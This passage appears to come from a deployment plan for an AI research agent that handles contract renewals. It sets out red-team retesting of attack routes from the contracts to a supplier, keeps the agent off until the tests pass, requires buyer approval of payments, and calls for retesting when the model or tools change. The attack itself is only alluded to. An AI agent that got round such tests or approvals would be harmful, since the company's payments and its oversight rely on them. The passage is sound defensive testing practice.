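The tester then repeats the attempt along all three routes from the contracts to the supplier. The tester also reruns the 40 ordinary renewals, in case some prices appear only after a search. Until both tests pass, the research agent stays switched off and a buyer looks up the prices. After that, the company can begin with five renewals, and a buyer approves every payment.

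The approval covers the versions the company tested. A new model requires rerunning the whole-chain tests, even if its developer reports better resistance to attacks. A new tool or a changed rule requires retesting the rules and handoffs it affects. The buyer responsible for the chain signs the approval and can withdraw it.
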